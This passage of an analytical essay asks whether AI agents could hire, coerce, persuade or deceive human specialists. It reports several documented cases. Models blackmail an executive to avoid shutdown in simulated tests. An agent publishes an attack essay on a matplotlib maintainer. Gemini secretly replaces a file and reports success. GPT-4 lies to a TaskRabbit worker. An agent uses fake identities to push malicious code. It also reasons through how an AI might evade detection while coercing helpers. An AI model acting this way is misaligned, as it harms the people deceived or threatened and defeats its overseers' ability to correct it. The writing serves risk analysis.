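Workers on the site could not reliably tell what kind of employer had posted a task. The site labeled the poster "human" on 300 of the 303 tasks, including all 99 from programmatic channels. Posters could also change their display names, and one account used three. Task descriptions gave instructions without explaining what the result was for. These are good conditions for finding an unwitting helper, a person who does a task without knowing whom it serves or what it is for.

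### How many of the employers were really AIs?

A post that arrives through a programmatic channel may still originate with a person, who can write a short program to post tasks or tell an agent exactly what to order. Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge this and look for further signs of automation. The busiest account on the AI-tool channel posted 20 tasks with a median gap of 28 seconds between them, which is too fast for someone typing, so software did the posting. But a simple script with no AI in it could post just as quickly, so the speed doesn't show who decided what to ask for. The estimate that 32.7 per cent of posting was automated could also be too low, because a program that controlled a web browser would have been counted as a person.

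The researchers also cite posts that told workers to send results to an address that, on any computer, refers to that same computer. They reasonably infer that a program wrote these posts. But a worker who followed the instruction would have sent the result to his own machine, so the employer would never have received it. Other posts from the same system gave addresses that could have worked, so the system may have been half-finished.

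One post that the researchers class as security-relevant is a request for someone to bring a cold soft drink to a particular man outside a venue in Barcelona at an exact time. Krook quotes what is evidently the same post, in which the agent explains that the drink is for "my human David". The agent did turn a message into a request for a physical delivery, but it did so on behalf of David, its owner, who presumably knew about it.

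Few of these offers led to recorded work. The 303 tasks had room for 12,049 workers, because one post can ask hundreds of people to do the same thing. Only 295 of those places, about 2.4 per cent, had been taken, though another count in the same paper gives 0.8 per cent. Some people may have worked without an official assignment. One of the researchers applied for a task to follow an Instagram page, did so, sent proof, and was never accepted or paid. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that many customers got free work this way, since 35 of the 37 tasks marked as completed showed no places taken. One test and these database records are weak evidence, because customers may have lost interest and closed their tasks. Either way, a market in which workers often go unpaid will have trouble attracting people who have better offers.

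Their sample also comes from an unusual two weeks. More than half of the posts date from the launch week, when many people were trying the site out of curiosity. After that week, the programmatic share fell to 24.3 per cent. Although the site sells physical presence, 91.7 per cent of the tasks could be done from anywhere.

The site's later history suggests that it had plenty of workers but much less certain demand for them. Financial Express' *Beyond the bot* gives the site's own early figures of more than 160,000 people signed up and 81 agents posting jobs, or about two thousand people per agent. The start-up programme Y Combinator then took the company into its spring 2026 group. In Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* profile, Liteplo claims 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks, which would be four cents a month per user.

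Later in 2026, RentAHuman claimed on its home page to have more than 787,000 profiles. It advertised jobs such as displaying a sign on a busy corner, comparing designs and testing software, and customers could choose a worker themselves or have their AI agent do it. The company now appears to be seeking human customers as well as agents. The number of profiles measures how many people are curious or looking for money, so it is weak evidence of how much work agents buy.

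### From errands to expertise

Photographing a shopfront takes far less skill than getting a laboratory process to work, but some tasks on the site did require skilled people. The robot shell needed a 3D modeller. An account with the display name "Cursor Agent", after a tool that writes code, posted seven software and design jobs. Mehta and Deshkumar suggest that coding assistants could hand work to people this way without the programmer noticing, though they can't rule out that a person was running the account. This kind of skilled work is easy to buy online because the worker needs only a computer, and the customer can check the result by running the program or opening the file.

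Laboratory and industrial work is harder to buy. A contract laboratory, which runs experiments for outside customers, usually starts with a quotation and a written scope of work. It expects the customer to be an organisation, and it wants to know who will sign, who will pay and where to send the results. Companies that make DNA to order commonly check the customer and the requested sequence, because some sequences are dangerous. An engineering firm will want to know what a structure or machine is for, because a licensed engineer may have to sign the drawings and can lose their licence over them.

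Ordinary employment has its own checks. An employer in the United States has to examine documents showing that a new employee may work there. It also needs a tax number, and has to name an individual as the responsible party when it applies for one. An AI agent acting alone could not fill that role. Andon Labs handles these requirements for Luna's staff.

An anonymous agent with a cryptocurrency wallet would find it much harder to commission a laboratory study than to hire someone to photograph a building. Price is part of the reason, since a contract study can easily cost thousands of dollars, but Luna's $100,000 would have paid for several. The larger obstacle is that sellers expect to be able to identify their customers. This protection is uneven, because some suppliers check less carefully when they want the business.

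A conqueror who recruited a siege engineer had most of what he needed, because the engineer could work wherever there was timber, rope and labour. A modern specialist often depends on equipment that an institution owns and colleagues share. An AI that hired the institution would get both the expert and the equipment, but more people would see the order and might ask about it.

Advice is easier to buy, because an expert can answer questions for an hour without a laboratory and often without asking much about the customer. A large online market for people's judgement already exists. Sacra's *Prolific*, an investor-research profile, estimates that the company Prolific, which supplies vetted people for research and for testing AI systems, reached annualised revenue of $350 million in April 2026. That is more than a thousand times Liteplo's figure for RentAHuman when annualised. Neither figure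 is audited, but the gap is so wide that this hardly matters. Prolific's customers are researchers and companies, so its revenue shows that experts will sell their time through a website, but not that they sell it to AI agents. Advice also leaves out whatever the expert cannot put into words, which may be what the AI lacks.

Checking expert work is also harder. Like the Arabs with their carpenter at Silos, an AI that bought a batch of cells might not be able to tell good work from bad luck or sabotage, because a photograph of a flask doesn't show whether the culture will work as it should. The AI could send a sample to a second laboratory, but that would require another contract, and more people would then know something about the project. It would have some advantages over the Arabs, since it could read every relevant paper, spot inconsistent numbers, and test software by running it. It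 would have the most trouble checking know-how that shows only in the finished object, which is the kind siege engineers supplied.

### Does any of this amount to much?

There are good grounds for scepticism. The sums are small, most of the places on RentAHuman stayed empty, and each of Andon Labs' agents had a human owner, as did an unknown share of the accounts on the marketplace. Qazinform's *AI now hires humans for physical world tasks* reports that in many cases people still seemed to be setting up the tasks or testing the site. Barmann's *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (2026) calls Andon Market a shop with no clear purpose except to advertise the start-up. On this view, agents have shown that they can spend a company's money, under the company's name, on workers the company employs, which is far from showing that they could recruit engineers against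 the wishes of everyone around them.

I think the sceptic is right about the present evidence, but the reply doesn't depend on agents escaping from their owners. Petersson expects AI systems to be "bottlenecked by physical labour" and therefore to become employers. He sells this idea for a living, so his confidence counts for little, but the mechanism is ordinary. If agents turn out to be useful managers, companies will routinely give them budgets, accounts and staff, as they do with human managers. A misaligned agent in such a post would already have most of what it needs to hire people. The job would give it the access to experts that the conqueror got by winning battles.

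This makes customer checks less effective. A supplier checks whether the customer is a real company with a good reason to buy, but is much less likely to learn who inside the company decided to place the order. An AI agent buying laboratory services for an established biotechnology firm would therefore pass the customer check. Checks on the order itself, such as DNA sequence screening, would still apply.

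An improper order is easier to miss when it resembles the agent's ordinary work. If Luna commissioned a cell culture, somebody at Andon Labs would surely ask why a shop that sells candles and board games needed one. The same order from an agent that buys fifty such studies a month might go through without comment. The risk is therefore greater in firms that already use agents to buy specialist work than on a website for errands, and none of the trials described here took place in such a firm.

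Petersson expects such firms to be some way off. He told *Fortune* that AI could already run a vending machine business, but might need two years to run something like Walmart and five for health care. He attributed the delay to regulation and the unpredictability of physical work, not a lack of intelligence. These are rough guesses from someone with a stake in the answer, but they suggest that even an enthusiast expects specialist fields to come late, which leaves companies time to decide which purchases an agent may make without a person's approval.

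## Could an AI coerce specialists into working for it?

An AI that couldn't pay a specialist, or couldn't get past a supplier's checks, might try to force someone to help. It would need a threat the victim believes, a way to watch the victim, and a way to judge the work. Conquerors could usually threaten an engineer credibly and watch him, because they held him, and often his family, captive. The Avars, for instance, could have killed Busas.

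An AI without physical force could threaten people mainly through information, reputation and money. It could reveal a secret, spread an accusation or empty an account, and an agent that manages staff could threaten to dismiss them. For a threat to work, the victim also has to believe that obeying will end the trouble. When Qubilai honoured his two foreign engineers, others could see that he treated useful men well. But an AI that is hiding its project can't advertise how it treats people who obey. It can also easily keep a copy of a secret forever, so a victim who gives in once should expect a second demand.

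An AI agent with access to a company's email can read every message at any hour, but it can't hear what the victim tells a colleague in the car park. Every threat also risks exposing the AI, because at least one person then knows that something is wrong.

### Blackmail in a simulated company

The best-known evidence that AI models will make such threats comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). The researchers gave each model the role of Alex, an agent that oversaw email at a fictional company and could send messages without approval. The model learned from the emails that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was about to have it shut down and replaced, and that he was having an affair. The researchers never told the model to blackmail anyone, but in the main version they did tell it to serve American interests, a goal the company was moving away from.

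The researchers ran 16 models 100 times each. They also ran a version without the conflict over goals, in which the replacement model would have the same aims. These are some of the results:

| Model | Blackmail with replacement and goal conflict | Blackmail with replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
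| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |

Anthropic largely accepts that the scenario was contrived. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the rest of the board were out of reach, and that anyone who took over from Kyle would agree with him. The researchers also kept rewriting the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. The rates therefore don't show how often a model would blackmail somebody at work. But the models made threats without being told to, and an explicit rule against using personal affairs as leverage only reduced Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96 to 37 per cent. In control runs with no replacement and no goal conflict, no model blackmailed anyone.

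A model might also have treated the scenario as a story. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in a test, it blackmailed Kyle in 55.1 per cent of the runs it called real and 6.5 per cent of those it called a test. This suggests that the threats weren't just play-acting, although a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour. Asking the question also greatly reduced the blackmail rate. Even if the model had blackmailed Kyle in every run where it gave no verdict, the overall rate would have been about 30 per cent.

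The experiments measured whether a model would send a threat, but they couldn't test whether the threat would work, since Kyle didn't exist. The demand was also easy to check, because Alex would still be running if Kyle cancelled the shutdown. If Alex had demanded that he design a machine, it would have had to wait for the design and then work out whether it was any good.

### Have newer models stopped?

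According to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic reports that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onward have not blackmailed anyone in this test, following changes to the training data and methods. The 2025 rates are therefore out of date for Claude. Anthropic still considers the wider problem unsolved, and a perfect score on this test is less reassuring than one on a new test, because anyone can download this one and a model may recognise it.

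*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) looked for failures other than blackmail in newer models from six developers. In simulations, agents secretly changed code, helped a user commit fraud, mislabelled transcripts and coached people to disclose confidential information. The researchers weren't trying to measure how common blackmail still is, but their results give some reason to think that developers have fixed blackmail more thoroughly than models' general willingness to act against the people in charge.

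### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In 2025, Anthropic knew of no case of this kind outside experiments. A possible case came in February 2026, when an AI agent called MJ Rathbun tried to contribute to matplotlib, a free, volunteer-maintained library for drawing charts. According to its blog post *First Open Source Contribution* (2026), the agent mechanically replaced 52 uses of one command with faster alternatives, and the first version failed the project's automatic checks almost immediately.

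Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, closed the request. The project requires that a human understand any new code, and he had written up this task for beginners to learn from. The agent then researched him and published an essay of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. Willison notes that the agent replied to the refusal with a link to the essay. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the essay presented invented details as fact. The agent later apologised.

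It is unclear how much a person had to do with this. The agent's operator came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. In the statement that Shambaugh reproduces, the operator describes sending short replies such as "you respond, dont ask me", and denies ordering the attack or reading the essay before it went up. The statement also includes the line "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The operator probably left out a "not", since the line otherwise makes little sense between the denials on either side, but nobody can confirm this.

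The agent's personality file contained the description "scientific programming God" and the instruction "Don't stand down", but no instruction to harm anyone. The agent could edit this file, and the operator doesn't know when the line about not standing down appeared.

Shambaugh puts the odds at 75 per cent that the agent acted without direction, 20 per cent that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5 per cent that a person was pretending to be an AI. The best independent evidence is his activity log, which shows that the account worked for 59 hours without a break and that the essay appeared eight hours in. No person typed for that long, but somebody could have sent a single instruction in the eighth hour, as Shambaugh conceded in an interview with Weiss (2026), in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*.

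404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* calls Rathbun an "alleged" agent and points out that people had been passing off their own posts as AI behaviour on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Shambaugh's estimate seems reasonable, but much of the case that no human directed Rathbun depends on the operator's word.

The pressure on Shambaugh failed. The maintainers did not accept the code, and they later decided that the speed gain was too fragile to justify the change, whoever wrote it. Shambaugh told Weiss that he was never afraid and that the attack didn't bother him personally. But he was an unusually hard target, because he recognised the author as an AI agent, had already removed his personal details from data brokers, and had time to draft a public reply the same day.

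The essay had more effect on onlookers. Shambaugh's impression was that about a quarter of the comments he happened to read took the agent's side, generally where someone had linked to its essay rather than to his account. That much support for the agent might have frightened someone who depended on strangers' opinions for work. The agent gained nothing from it. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its account went quiet.

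The essay looks more like retaliation than coercion, although Lynch and colleagues describe it as an attempt to coerce Shambaugh into reversing his decision. A coercer threatens harm and offers to spare the victim who gives in, but the agent published first, and the passages Shambaugh quotes contain no offer to withdraw anything. The agent was also seeking permission, which a maintainer can grant with a click. Neither this case nor the blackmail experiments involved an AI trying to extort skilled work.

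### Why is skilled work hard to extort?

An expert under threat can stall, make mistakes on purpose or go for help, and the coercer may not be able to tell. Suppose a laboratory procedure fails half the time even when the technician is honest. An honest technician has a 1 in 32 chance of failing five times in a row, so sabotage might not look likely until the fifth failure. At two weeks per attempt, the coercer has lost ten weeks by then. Sabotage would be harder to detect if the technician let some attempts succeed.

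If an AI blackmailing a specialist reveals the secret after the first failure, it may be punishing someone who was doing their best, and it has nothing left to threaten with. If it waits, a saboteur gains time. A conqueror faced a similar problem when a captive engineer built a bad catapult, but he could increase the punishment gradually and keep the man at work.

A coerced expert might secretly sabotage an AI's project, as an AI did to its employers in one simulation by Lynch and colleagues. Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment it was helping with, and the project lead overruled it. The model then replaced a file the experiment depended on with one that had the right format but contained only zeros. The run finished normally, and the model reported success. It admitted the change only when the project lead asked directly about unreported changes. In 20 runs of the scenario, it interfered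 19 times and hid what it had done 11 times. If a team with full access to its own computers can miss this, an AI judging a stranger's laboratory work through a camera could easily miss it too.

A modern victim can also tell the police, an employer and perhaps the company that runs the AI, whereas an engineer in a Mongol camp had nobody to turn to. Help may be slow. Shambaugh points out that no central body can switch off agents that run on personal computers, and that tracing one to its owner could take one court order to the website and another to an email provider. Even so, a report to the police would prompt a search for the AI before it had got what it wanted.

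An AI could make coercion easier by hiring people first and threatening them later. If it paid someone for a slightly illegal job, that person would have a secret to protect and would be less likely to report the AI to the police. The AI wouldn't need to search their email for an existing secret, such as an affair. However, this wouldn't help the AI judge their work.

Coercion works better for obtaining access than for obtaining know-how, because access is easier to check. The AI can test a password in seconds, and an approved purchase or an unlocked door is nearly as easy to check. Software is harder, since code with a hidden flaw may pass every test, and practical skill like a siege engineer's is harder still.

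### German specialists in the Soviet Union

After the Second World War, the Soviet Union forced large numbers of experts to work for it, and many of them did useful work. Around three thousand German experts worked there, according to Mick's *Serving Two Dictators*. Soviet forces took most of them on one night in October 1946, putting some 2,300 experts and their families on trains. More than a thousand aviation specialists had been on the government's list since April, according to Sobolev and Khazanov's *German Specialists in the USSR*. Air & Space Magazine reports that the operation used about 2,500 security officers, roughly one for each expert, and that its planner relied on surprise to keep the Germans from running away.

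Most of these people had already been working for the Soviets in occupied Germany, where a research job was a quick way out of hunger. The physicist Heinz Barwich, who had gone to the Soviet Union earlier, said he went because he had three small children, a fourth on the way and no job. But only a few of the specialists had meant to leave Germany, and they saw the deportation as a breach of contract. Most of the people the Soviets forced to move had therefore already agreed to do the work, which made coercion easier than it would be with unwilling strangers.

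The rocket engineers contributed most in the first two years. Helmut Gröttrup's team helped Soviet engineers reproduce the German V-2 rocket with local materials, launch twenty rebuilt V-2s and find out why some failed. Mick describes scientists who kept trying to solve technical problems then and complained about anything that slowed them down. Some would have worked for any state that let them carry out their projects. Their example suggests that coerced experts don't always sabotage the work, though professional ambition seems to have kept them trying more than fear did.

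The Soviets could also check the Germans' work. Before the deportation, more than 700 Soviet specialists had worked beside the Germans at the rocket works in Germany. The Soviets had original V-2s to compare with the copies, and a chief designer, Sergei Korolev, who understood both. An AI that turned to coercion because it lacked practical know-how would have no such staff to check the work.

The Soviets got less from the German specialists than they might have because of the way they controlled them. RussianSpaceWeb describes a branch of the rocket institute on the lake island of Gorodomlya that employed German engineers but kept them apart from the main programme. Most of the German specialists had little say in technical goals, according to Mick, so they had few chances to correct a bad plan.

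A CIA document describes German scientists who were guarded on and off duty and were irritated by it. But the guards couldn't force a scientist to keep designing. In 1950 Gröttrup refused to continue with other Soviet projects, and the Soviets replaced him as head of the German team.

By then the Soviets no longer needed him much. Walled-In Berlin, a memoirist's website, dates the Germans' exclusion from new rocket development to mid-1948 and the return of most of them to the end of 1950, though neither date is certain. The Soviets most likely sent them home because Soviet engineers had learned what the Germans could teach, while foreigners who wanted to leave remained a risk to secrecy. The Mongols, by contrast, kept drafting outsiders for decades.

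The CIA document says the first scientists returned in 1949 and mentions a "cooling off" period before they went home, presumably so that their knowledge would be out of date by the time they could talk freely. An AI could not confine a former victim in this way, so it would have to keep its threat believable for as long as the secret mattered, even after the work was finished.

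## Could an AI persuade or deceive specialists into helping?

Specialists who work under threat have a reason to do the job badly or tell somebody, unlike those who believe in the project or see nothing odd about it. An AI could get help without threats from three sorts of people, who differ in how much they know. Suppose again that it wants a technician to grow a cell culture.

A convinced helper knows that she is working for an AI and approves. She may think it would run things better than people do, or she may dislike the people it is working against, as some of the Chinese engineers who joined Chinggis Khan disliked the Jin. The AI must still keep her from learning anything that would change her mind, such as that it has lied to her about its goals. If she does change her mind, she can expose a great deal.

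A misled helper is wrong about who he is working for or why. He may think that a start-up needs a culture for vaccine research. The deception fails if he finds out that the start-up has no staff or that nobody there is developing a vaccine, and he might learn this from one phone call.

A compartmentalised helper knows only her own task. She has a written protocol and a numbered flask, and nobody has told her anything false. The recruiter must keep her from learning what the other helpers are doing, because she might then work out what their combined work is for.

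### Can AI out-argue skilled people?

AI models can already argue more persuasively than people who argue for a living, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models.

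In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders shifted opinion by these amounts, compared with the control group:

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Average shift |
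|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 points |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 8 more hours, using the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 points |

The AI models managed about 13 points. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics themselves and were competing for prizes of up to £1,000. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

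Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It answered in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When limited to roughly the debaters' length and pace, the AI did no better than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

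This creates a problem for an AI trying to pass as a human colleague. In a live chat, it would have to give up its advantage by writing at a human pace, or risk being detected. It would still argue about as well as a coached debater, though, and it could send long emails without arousing suspicion.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years brought in 6.6p more per person, and the AI, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, brought in 21.3p more.

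Both effects had weakened by September 2026, when the researchers contacted participants again. This was usually ten months after the conversation for the first two experiments and about five for the others. Among those who rated the policies again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations.

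### Would this work on an expert?

Participants risked nothing by changing a rating, and the pound was a gift, but a specialist who agrees to suspicious work may risk her job or her freedom. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that AI may be more or less persuasive when the stakes are higher, and they cite earlier work in which its effects on attitudes were unrelated to its effects on behaviour. A technician could be persuaded that an experiment is important and still refuse to run it at night without telling her manager.

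Expertise might offer some protection. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. The difference is modest, but even the better-informed participants were ordinary members of the public. A professional chemist knows far more about chemistry than they did about policy, and she would probably notice if an AI made many false claims about reactions. However, an AI would mostly need to mislead her about who the customer is and why they want the work, and her training doesn't help her much with that.

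The fading matters less for an afternoon's work than for a year-long project. An AI could talk to a helper every day, but these experiments did not test whether repeated conversations sustain the effect. They also paired strangers, so they provide little evidence about an AI that someone has worked with for months.

The results are averages, whereas an AI looking for a few helpers needs only a few unusual people. It could approach thousands, be refused by nearly all of them, and work with the rest. But anyone who refuses can also report the approach, so the risk of exposure grows with each refusal. How well this works depends on how many people report the approach for each one who agrees. The experiments didn't measure this, since their participants had nothing to report.

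They are also poor evidence about convinced helpers, because the researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Earlier research has not found that labelling a message as AI-written makes it less persuasive. But agreeing to work for an AI is a much bigger step than accepting its argument about tax policy.

Krook describes the criminal case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot companion in 2021 that he meant to assassinate the Queen. The chatbot called this wise and told him he could do it. Chail was carrying a crossbow when police arrested him, and the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he had acted. He was mentally ill and had brought the plan to the chatbot himself. The case is evidence that a chatbot can strengthen an existing intention, which is easier than creating one in a specialist who is content with her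 job.

### The protests over GPT-4o

An AI that people use every day may win more loyalty than a stranger in an experiment. In August 2025 OpenAI removed its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT and made the newer GPT-5 the default. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, point out that GPT-4o was only flattering people by reflex, and ask what an AI could do if it were trying to gather supporters. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a researcher's similar worry that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal.

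Some of the attachment was clearly strong. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from nine days of that August. About 27 per cent expressed a personal bond with the model, and about 13 per cent described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. But the posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who post under a protest hashtag are likely to be the most upset. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts over eight months and found that many also concerned how OpenAI had managed the change, which customers can object to without being attached to the model.

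The second time, on 13 February 2026, protests didn't stop OpenAI from retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. For every hundred million users, that is a hundred thousand people, which would be enough for an AI seeking a few devoted helpers. It is much less clear what such people would do for it. The protesters were asking a company to keep a service they enjoyed, and they gave up little by posting publicly. A specialist persuaded to help an AI would have to make a sacrifice and keep it secret.

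### What did the TaskRabbit worker believe?

The best-known lie by an AI to a hired worker dates from 2023, and ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* gives the full record. ARC Evals, a research group testing GPT-4 for dangerous abilities, told the model to hire someone on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. The worker was to open an account with a service that solves CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep programs out.

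The worker opened the account, but GPT-4 faced another CAPTCHA when it tried to log in. It sent him a picture of the puzzle and he solved it. When a second one appeared, he asked, with a laughing emoji, whether he was dealing with a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told him it had a vision impairment, and he solved the second puzzle too. GPT-4 gave him five stars and a 10 per cent tip, but the puzzle had expired by the time it went back to the website.

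GPT-4 came up with the lie itself, but the researchers supplied almost everything else. They gave it a false name, a TaskRabbit login and a debit card with $250 on it. A researcher carried out its browsing commands by hand. When GPT-4 decided to pass the first login puzzle to another copy of itself, which wouldn't have helped, the researcher replaced that idea with a hint to ask the worker again. Newer agents can use a browser themselves, so the help GPT-4 received is no longer a good guide to what an AI needs. The worker's side of the exchange is less outdated. He had a small, harmless-looking job and a customer with a plausible excuse, and checking the story would have taken more effort than solving the puzzle.

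People also act on false information from AI when nobody is trying to deceive them. Yudkowsky and Soares mention hundreds of people who turned up for a nonexistent Halloween parade because of an AI's output. Going to a parade takes an evening at most, so people have even less reason to check.

### The maintainer who said no

By 2026, agents could deceive people without this sort of assistance. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, concerns a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

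In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. After someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real harm.

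The test conditions made this more likely. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules, but agents also went out of bounds in some runs with correct instructions. AISI cannot yet say how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The rate of one in five is therefore weak evidence about the models that the public uses.

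Outside experts disagreed about how worrying this was. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said that when you ask an AI system to hack, "it hacks", and that talk of AI going rogue can hide the decisions people made. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety group Apollo Research, was more worried because agents from several developers keep using methods that nobody authorised. Both views fit the facts. Mitchell is right that the agent was pursuing the goal it had been given, but nobody gave it the idea of inventing colleagues, and an agent with worse goals could use the same method.

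The refusal, however, suggests that specialists can resist an AI's persuasion. The agent used more than one identity and was apparently persistent, but it still failed to persuade one open-source maintainer to click a button. Scott Shambaugh, another maintainer, also held out against pressure from an AI when he turned down the agent that attacked him in February. Part of a maintainer's job is to be suspicious of strangers' code, while the TaskRabbit worker had no such role. A specialist's resistance may therefore depend less on how clever she is than on whether checking the request is part of her job.

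Two cases are too few to establish this, and successful deceptions are less likely to come to light. AISI's test is less prone to the second problem than most evidence, because staff reviewed the records of all 122 runs and would probably have found a maintainer who gave in. But AISI also warns that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on people being alert.

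Like the agent that attacked Shambaugh, this one needed only a maintainer's approval. To get know-how by deception, an AI would have to maintain a false story through weeks of work with a specialist whose job involves asking questions.

### Work without explanations at Oak Ridge

Helpers who each know only their own part of a project have no false story to see through, and they have worked together on an enormous scale. During the Second World War, the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated the kind of uranium needed for the American atomic bomb from the rest, according to the National Park Service's *Y-12 National Security Complex*. More than 22,000 people worked there, and Ray Smith, the plant's historian, estimates that only about 100 of them would have known that the material was uranium.

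Many of the operators were young women just out of high school, who sat at panels and adjusted knobs to get as much output as possible from the separating machines. A history column from the Y-12 National Security Complex calls this complicated, tricky work, and notes that only people with doctorates had run the comparable machines at Berkeley. The women did better than a group of scientists in a contest described by Oak Ridge Today (2018). When something went wrong, the operators called a supervisor, while the scientists kept trying to work out the cause. Gladys Owens, an operator who knew only that the machine room would pull the bobby pins out of her hair, came back in 2004 and asked Smith to show her what she had been doing.

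So people can do difficult work very well without knowing what it is for, and in this contest ignorance may even have helped. But the scientists had already done the hardest part by designing the machines and reducing the job to watching a panel and turning knobs, and supervisors handled anything unusual. Leaders can divide work like this only if they understand it, so an AI that lacks the know-how can't write instructions that would let a beginner supply it. Oak Ridge is therefore good evidence that an AI which knew what to do could recruit many workers, but weak evidence that it could get missing expertise this way.

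An expert who is there to solve problems also needs context, as the baristas in Stockholm did when they warned their AI manager about the eggs. An AI could tell only a few experts the purpose, as the Americans did with their hundred or so, but it would have to convince or mislead those few.

Secrecy at Oak Ridge also had a government behind it. About 75,000 people lived and worked in a city that didn't appear on maps. Officials censored their letters, and operators noticed that colleagues who asked too many questions soon lost their jobs. Federal law made it a crime to pass on defence secrets. Although the workers weren't told what they were making, they knew whom they were working for, and had heard that the work was vital to winning a war most of them supported.

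An AI operating in secret would have none of this authority. It could leave out the explanation, as many of the posts on RentAHuman did, and stop hiring people who ask questions, but it couldn't read all their mail or have them prosecuted for talking. A worker today can also photograph the equipment and ask the internet what it is, whereas Gladys Owens had nowhere to look it up. The American government only had to keep the purpose from its workers until August 1945, when it dropped the bomb and announced what Oak Ridge had been for. An AI that needed helpers for longer would have more time to slip up.

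### Who is guilty if nobody knew?

A law against helping an AI commit a crime may not deter someone who doesn't know he is helping. Krook argues that such people may often be innocent in law. Most serious crimes require a guilty mind as well as a guilty act, and courts treat a person who unknowingly carries out another's crime as an innocent agent. He cites an old English case in which Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate a little and handed the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder and did not convict his wife.

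In that case the law could assign the guilt to Saunders, but if the planner is an AI, there may be nobody to assign it to. Krook imagines a user who tells an agent to make lots of money and later finds that it has set up an illegal pyramid scheme and hired people to run the company and its meetings. The user didn't intend a crime and the developer didn't foresee one. The agent isn't a legal person, and the workers may have thought the business was genuine. Across five scenarios with four parties each, Krook finds only one clear case of criminal liability, a user who deliberately orders a crime.

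That count makes the gap look larger than it is. Krook finds liability possible in ten more of the twenty outcomes, depending on what the person knew, intended or neglected. Five of the other nine concern the AI itself, which nobody expects to imprison. The twenty outcomes also aren't equally likely, so one in twenty isn't the chance that a real crime would lead to a conviction. The pyramid scheme is more troubling than the total, because everyone involved could be telling the truth about what they intended.

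The law gives a helper who becomes suspicious some reason to stop and report the work. According to Krook, a worker who takes a "don't ask questions" approach may count as wilfully ignorant, and a court may treat that as a guilty mind. If the user has disappeared, the worker may also be the only person the police can find, which gives them a strong reason to look for a charge against him. This makes it risky for an AI to explain the work, because each true thing it tells a helper makes the work easier to do well but also makes it harder for him to carry on innocently.

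Specialists have less room to plead ignorance than people who run errands. A professional body can take away an engineer's licence for carelessness without proving that she meant harm, and an employer can dismiss a technician for running an unapproved experiment, whatever he believed about it. Krook would go further and make users and hired workers strictly liable, without proof of intent, for risks that are common knowledge. This would give workers a reason to ask who is hiring them, but it could also punish someone like the TaskRabbit worker, who asked and believed the answer.

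## Could an AI learn the skills itself instead?

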